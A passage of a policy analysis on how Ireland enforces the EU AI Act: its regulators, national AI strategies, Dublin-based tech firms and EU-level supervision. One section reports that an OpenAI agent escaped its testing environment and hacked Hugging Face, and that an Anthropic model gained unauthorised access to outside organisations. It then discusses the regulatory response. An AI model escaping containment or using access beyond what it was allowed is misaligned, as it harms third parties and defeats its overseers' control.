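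Hiring is not a financial service, so the job system falls outside that remit. The most likely regulator is the Workplace Relations Commission, which already handles complaints about discrimination at work. It would use the inspection powers in the Irish Act and need an adjudicator and the High Court to impose a fine. The same bank could therefore face two regulators and two procedures, even if it bought both systems from one supplier.

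The Data Protection Commission could investigate either system under data protection law because both process personal data, although it would not be the market surveillance authority for either. As one of the nine rights bodies, it could also seek documents through the Central Bank or the Workplace Relations Commission. The Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman could seek documents about the loan system in the same way if it needed them for its work.

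A rejected job applicant, like anyone else, can complain to the AI Office without having to work all this out. The Office may pass the complaint to a regulator and must tell the applicant if it does. The regulator can then investigate, pass the complaint on again or take no further action. The section on complaints does not require the regulator to tell the applicant which of these it has done.

Suppose both systems rely on the same method of human oversight, and the Central Bank accepts it but the Workplace Relations Commission does not. The AI Office could raise the matter in the cooperation forum that the Act requires it to run. It could also provide an expert opinion or support a joint investigation. But its listed functions do not include deciding which regulator is right, and the minister has no power to direct the office's coordination work.

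The two regulators could sign a cooperation agreement, which may allow one to hold back while the other deals with a case. That would help avoid duplicate investigations but not settle what the law means. Such agreements are optional, and a regulator that breaks one keeps all its powers. An adjudicator could refer the legal question to the High Court, but only once the hiring case had reached adjudication.

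### Is the distributed model the right choice?

The government's main argument for the distributed model is that existing regulators have the expertise. The Health Products Regulatory Authority already knows how medical devices fail, and the Central Bank knows how banks assess credit. A new agency would have to hire or borrow people with that knowledge. Many companies would also deal with a regulator they already know. These are good reasons to use the model where AI is part of a product or service that a regulator already supervises.

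They are weaker for uses that cut across sectors. Banks, hospitals and rail companies all hire people, so a single regulator per sector would give recruitment software several supervisors. Having the Workplace Relations Commission supervise all recruitment software would solve that problem but leave each employer with at least two supervisors. Any design would leave some overlap, because data protection and equality law apply alongside the AI Act.

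Resources are a more serious concern. Article 70's requirement for expert staff is a much greater burden for a small body like the Commission for Railway Regulation than for the Central Bank. Lynch and Davis suggest that the AI Office's duty to provide access to expertise may be intended to meet this requirement. That access could help with occasional technical questions, but a regulator also needs its own staff who can recognise a problem and know what to ask. The amount of expertise the office can lend will depend on the money and staff that ministers approve.

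The Health Service Executive's role as a market surveillance authority also raises a question of impartiality, because it runs public hospitals. If its remit covers AI systems that those hospitals use, it will be supervising itself. A clear division of work with the Health Products Regulatory Authority could reduce the problem.

Spain chose a more central design and was the first member state to set up a dedicated agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). Lynch and Davis quote AESIA's description of itself as a market surveillance authority and single point of contact that also supports innovation, especially in small firms. AESIA can therefore enforce the law itself, while the Irish office's listed functions are to support enforcement by others. A central agency can more easily apply one reading of the law across many sectors, but it has to build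 up knowledge of each one. AESIA also combines promotion with supervision, so Spain has not avoided the conflict between those roles.

The adjudicators, rather than the cooperation forum, may be Ireland's best chance of consistent decisions. They will eventually hear cases from eleven regulators, and they must consider relevant earlier decisions that the High Court has confirmed. This could produce a common reading of the AI Act without any regulator having to defer to another. But it will take years of cases, and the Central Bank and the consumer protection commission are outside the system. In the bank example, an adjudicator could rule on the hiring software but not on the loan software.

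## How do the national AI strategy and the large technology firms shape Ireland's approach?

The government that set up Ireland's AI regulators also wants AI companies to invest in the country and Irish firms to use their products. It has pursued these aims through three strategies since 2021, with increasing emphasis on growth. Ireland's success in attracting large technology firms also made it one of the EU's most important data protection regulators, but the AI Act gives it no comparable role.

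### Three strategies in five years

The government launched its first AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, in July 2021. It had eight strands and three principles. The Government of Ireland's *Progress Report on implementation of the National AI Strategy* lists the principles as a human-centric approach, openness to innovation, and good governance to build trust.

Changes in technology and law soon made that text out of date. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment published a refreshed version, *Ireland's National AI Strategy*, in November 2024. It has seven strands and describes the arrival of the first widely available chatbot in November 2022 as a "step change". The AI Act, only a proposal in 2021, had also become law, so officials had to plan for enforcement as well as principles.

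In February 2026 the government published a combined digital and AI strategy that runs to 2030, with 20 objectives and 90 actions. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's department, leads its delivery, according to the department's *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026).

| | 2021 strategy | 2024 refresh | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Good governance to build trust | Leadership in implementing the AI Act; technical standards; a regulatory sandbox | AI Office of Ireland; a sandbox; well-resourced regulators; simpler EU digital rules |
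| Adoption | Support for businesses and public services | A campaign aimed at small firms; guidelines for public bodies | Adoption targets for key sectors; an AI advisory unit for the public service |
| Skills | Policies to prepare the workforce | A new study of AI skills; more retraining; AI literacy in schools | A skills observatory; an online training platform; AI training for public servants |
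| Infrastructure | Secure data and connectivity | Better access to advanced computing; support for data centres | A national supercomputer; new subsea cables; a link to the EU's "AI factories" |

The government has kept many of its specific promises. Under the 2021 strategy it appointed an AI ambassador, Patricia Scanlon, who now chairs a council of independent advisers on AI. By late 2024 it had also doubled a grant for small firms' digital projects to €5,000 and trained about 500 public servants in AI. It has since set up the AI Office of Ireland and hosted an international AI summit, both of which were on the 2026 list.

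The sandbox is taking longer. The government promised one in 2024 and again in 2026, but the Irish Act permits the AI Office to create one without requiring it to. The aim of leading in implementation is also hard to reconcile with penalty rules that arrived almost a year late. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) promised a further law in autumn 2026 to deal with the omnibus and other remaining requirements.

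Many of the other commitments are to publish a plan, run a campaign or set up an observatory, which the government can do without changing much for workers or firms. This matters most for jobs. The 2024 refresh cites studies suggesting that AI will affect about a third of employment in Ireland. In the Department of the Taoiseach's *Introduction* (2026) to the new strategy, the government accepts that Ireland is more exposed to disruption than other advanced economies, and that women and younger workers are more likely to hold exposed jobs. Its main responses are better labour market data and more training.

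The government's language on regulation has changed too. In 2024 it emphasised public trust, which it hoped the AI Act would strengthen. In its full 2026 strategy, the Department of the Taoiseach's *Digital Ireland*, it promises regulators enough staff but also wants to encourage "an approach that enables innovation and competitiveness". But it remains open to further regulation; the strategy commits Ireland to discussing with the Commission additions to the AI Act's list of banned practices, as part of its work on online safety.

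### The firms in Dublin

Eight of the leading providers of foundation models, the large models that underlie most current AI products, have their European headquarters in Ireland, according to the strategy's introduction. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin. The government treats this concentration as an asset and promises closer partnerships with industry.

Large American firms also own much of the country's computing infrastructure. *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (Kitson, 2026) presents figures from a KPMG report commissioned by the Department of Enterprise. Ireland has 72 operational data centre buildings, but very large facilities on nine sites hold 88% of their computing capacity. KPMG names Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of the operators. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, compared with 28%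 for all homes.

Data centres create few permanent jobs. Patrick Bresnihan, a researcher at Maynooth University, puts the number at 3,300 in an AFP article published by eNCA, *EU takes a page from Ireland's AI playbook* (2026), and wants a moratorium on new data centres. That figure excludes the same companies' office staff, so it is better evidence against building more data centres than against hosting the firms. Offices and data centres give Ireland different kinds of influence, but neither gives it control of the models. The KPMG study expressly excluded the risks of foreign ownership.

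### What a Dublin headquarters means in law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data across borders answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main EU establishment. For a firm that runs its European business from Dublin, that regulator is usually the Irish Data Protection Commission, even when the people who complain live in France or Poland.

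Ireland has great influence over these cases, but regulators in other states can object to its draft decisions. If the regulators cannot agree, a board of EU data protection authorities settles the dispute. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but after the board intervened in 2021 the final fine was €225 million.

The AI Act has no equivalent lead regulator for AI systems, so national authorities act on the systems in their own markets. If a Dublin company sells recruitment software in France, the French authority can investigate without waiting for Ireland. An Irish authority can act on a system used in Cork even if its provider is based in Berlin. The European AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, wherever their European headquarters are.

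The omnibus moved more supervision to Brussels. The original Act already let the European AI Office supervise systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The amended Act gives that office sole supervision of certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms. Google and Meta, both with European headquarters in Dublin, own several of these platforms. Irish regulators will therefore have little say under the AI Act over some of the AI products that Europeans use most.

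| Problem | Law | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fails to assess the risks of a powerful general-purpose model | AI Act | European AI Office |
| An AI feature in a very large online platform breaks the rules | AI Act | European AI Office |
| An Irish employer misuses a hiring system that a software firm built on another company's model | AI Act | Irish market surveillance authority |
| A company with its main EU establishment in Dublin unlawfully trains a model on personal data | GDPR | Data Protection Commission |

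The government says in the strategy's introduction that it will work to simplify EU digital law by "leveraging the Country-of-Origin principle", under which a company answers mainly to the state where it is established. It argues that this gives companies legal certainty and helps the single market. Companies would find one regulator easier to deal with than 27. But the principle concentrates power in the states that host the most companies, and a weak regulator in one of them can leave people unprotected across the EU. The EU has avoided this risk for the most powerful AI models by making the Commission responsible for them.

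### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The first major enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models shows how little formal power Ireland has over them. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the European AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

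On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could eventually fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

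No Irish authority decides whether to open these cases or how they end. Ireland has a seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the European AI Office must consult before it evaluates a model. Irish market surveillance authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it. Every other member state has the same rights, so the companies' offices in Dublin give Ireland no additional ones.

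The Data Protection Commission is best placed to act independently against such a company. If an escaped agent exposed personal data, the GDPR could apply alongside the AI Act, and the Irish regulator would lead if the company had its main EU establishment in Ireland. In August 2024, the regulator went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice. But data protection law does not provide a general test of whether a developer can contain a dangerous model.

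The Commission's cases may also fail because the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the exemption would also bind Irish authorities.

### The presidency, the summit and the Dublin Declaration

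Ireland has more influence over the making of EU law, at least until its Council presidency ends in December 2026. Its ministers chair most Council meetings, and its officials look for compromises between member states. The presidency came too late for the omnibus, but AI remained high on the agenda. EU leaders were due to discuss sovereignty, competitiveness and safety when they met in Dublin in November (Carolan, 2026, *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*).

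The presidency's main AI event was the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October. The Department of Enterprise organised it around three themes: applied AI, infrastructure and "The AI Opportunity Ahead". The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union mentioned a "trusted regulatory environment" among the topics, but enforcement was not a main theme. A co-founder of Google DeepMind did raise safety, calling recent incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced in a speech in Dublin that day that the European AI Office had started enforcing the rules on advanced models.

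Carolan (2026), in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*, reported from the venue that industry executives dominated the agenda of an Irish AI event. Protesters outside objected to the lack of independent voices and to AI's environmental, social and military effects. The organisers added a trade union speaker only after members of a parliamentary committee challenged the minister about the absence of workers' representatives. The state spent €341,000 from its presidency budget on the event, and two state agencies contributed further sums that the government did not disclose. Carolan has long campaigned for stricter standards for technology companies, but the late change to the programme is on record and supports the protesters' complaint about the lack of independent voices. That complaint also applies to the IIEA's own AI panels.

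The government also launched the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. Its signatories promise to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data and AI capabilities. Italy and Spain did not sign. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, signed for Ireland. She also introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Microsoft's president Brad Smith.

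Kitson presents the argument of the technology columnist Marie Boran, who sees a contradiction in this. Boran notes that the declaration neither defines sovereignty nor says on whom Europe depends, though for Ireland the answer is clearly the United States. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American companies even if it is stored in Dublin. Boran argues that Ireland cannot credibly promise to reduce dependence while advertising itself as a base for the companies Europe depends on.

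The government's strategy supports reducing dependencies "in an open manner", with continued access to foreign markets and partners. Ireland can welcome an American company's investment and still make sure that hospitals or tax offices could change supplier in an emergency. But this approach is incomplete, because Ireland would have to say which dependencies are critical and pay for alternatives. Allen defines sovereignty as Europe's ability to enforce its own policies, which is a more practical test. By that test, the Commission's handling of OpenAI and Anthropic will matter more than the nationality of the companies that own Dublin's data centres.

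### Does hosting the firms help or weaken regulation?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has spent years investigating some of the world's largest technology firms, and the AI Office can draw on that experience. The Digital Regulators Group, which brings together the regulators for data protection, media, communications and consumer protection, strongly supports the government's aim of making Ireland a trusted "digital regulatory hub". Its support is weaker evidence that the plan will work, because the strategy that sets out this aim also promises to strengthen the group.

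IDA Ireland has an interest in a favourable answer. The title of its October 2026 article in the Irish Times, "Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks", sums up the government's position well. The two aims are often compatible, since companies value clear rules and a regulator that understands their products. But they conflict when a regulator has to order an important employer to withdraw a product or pay a large fine. Smyth's post combines AI policy with trade promotion, so one minister is responsible for both aims.

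The record so far does not prove that dependence has made Ireland reluctant to enforce the law. Ireland appeared cautious in the WhatsApp case but ready to move quickly against X. The Irish AI Act gives officers strong powers of search. In September 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, endorsed a declaration at the United Nations calling for more oversight of advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). But a declaration is easy to endorse, and the new powers are only months old. How Irish regulators treat a large local employer in a difficult case will be much better evidence.

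Ireland's dependence on large technology firms may matter more when it negotiates EU law than when it enforces it. The Commission's control over the most powerful models limits the harm that a timid Irish regulator could do, but there is no similar check on the government's positions in the Council, where it argues for simpler digital rules and a larger role for the country of origin. Simpler rules could help small Irish companies as much as large American ones, so supporting them does not by itself show undue influence. Support for the country-of-origin principle is stronger evidence, because the principle most benefits companies that serve the whole EU from one base, many of them in Dublin.
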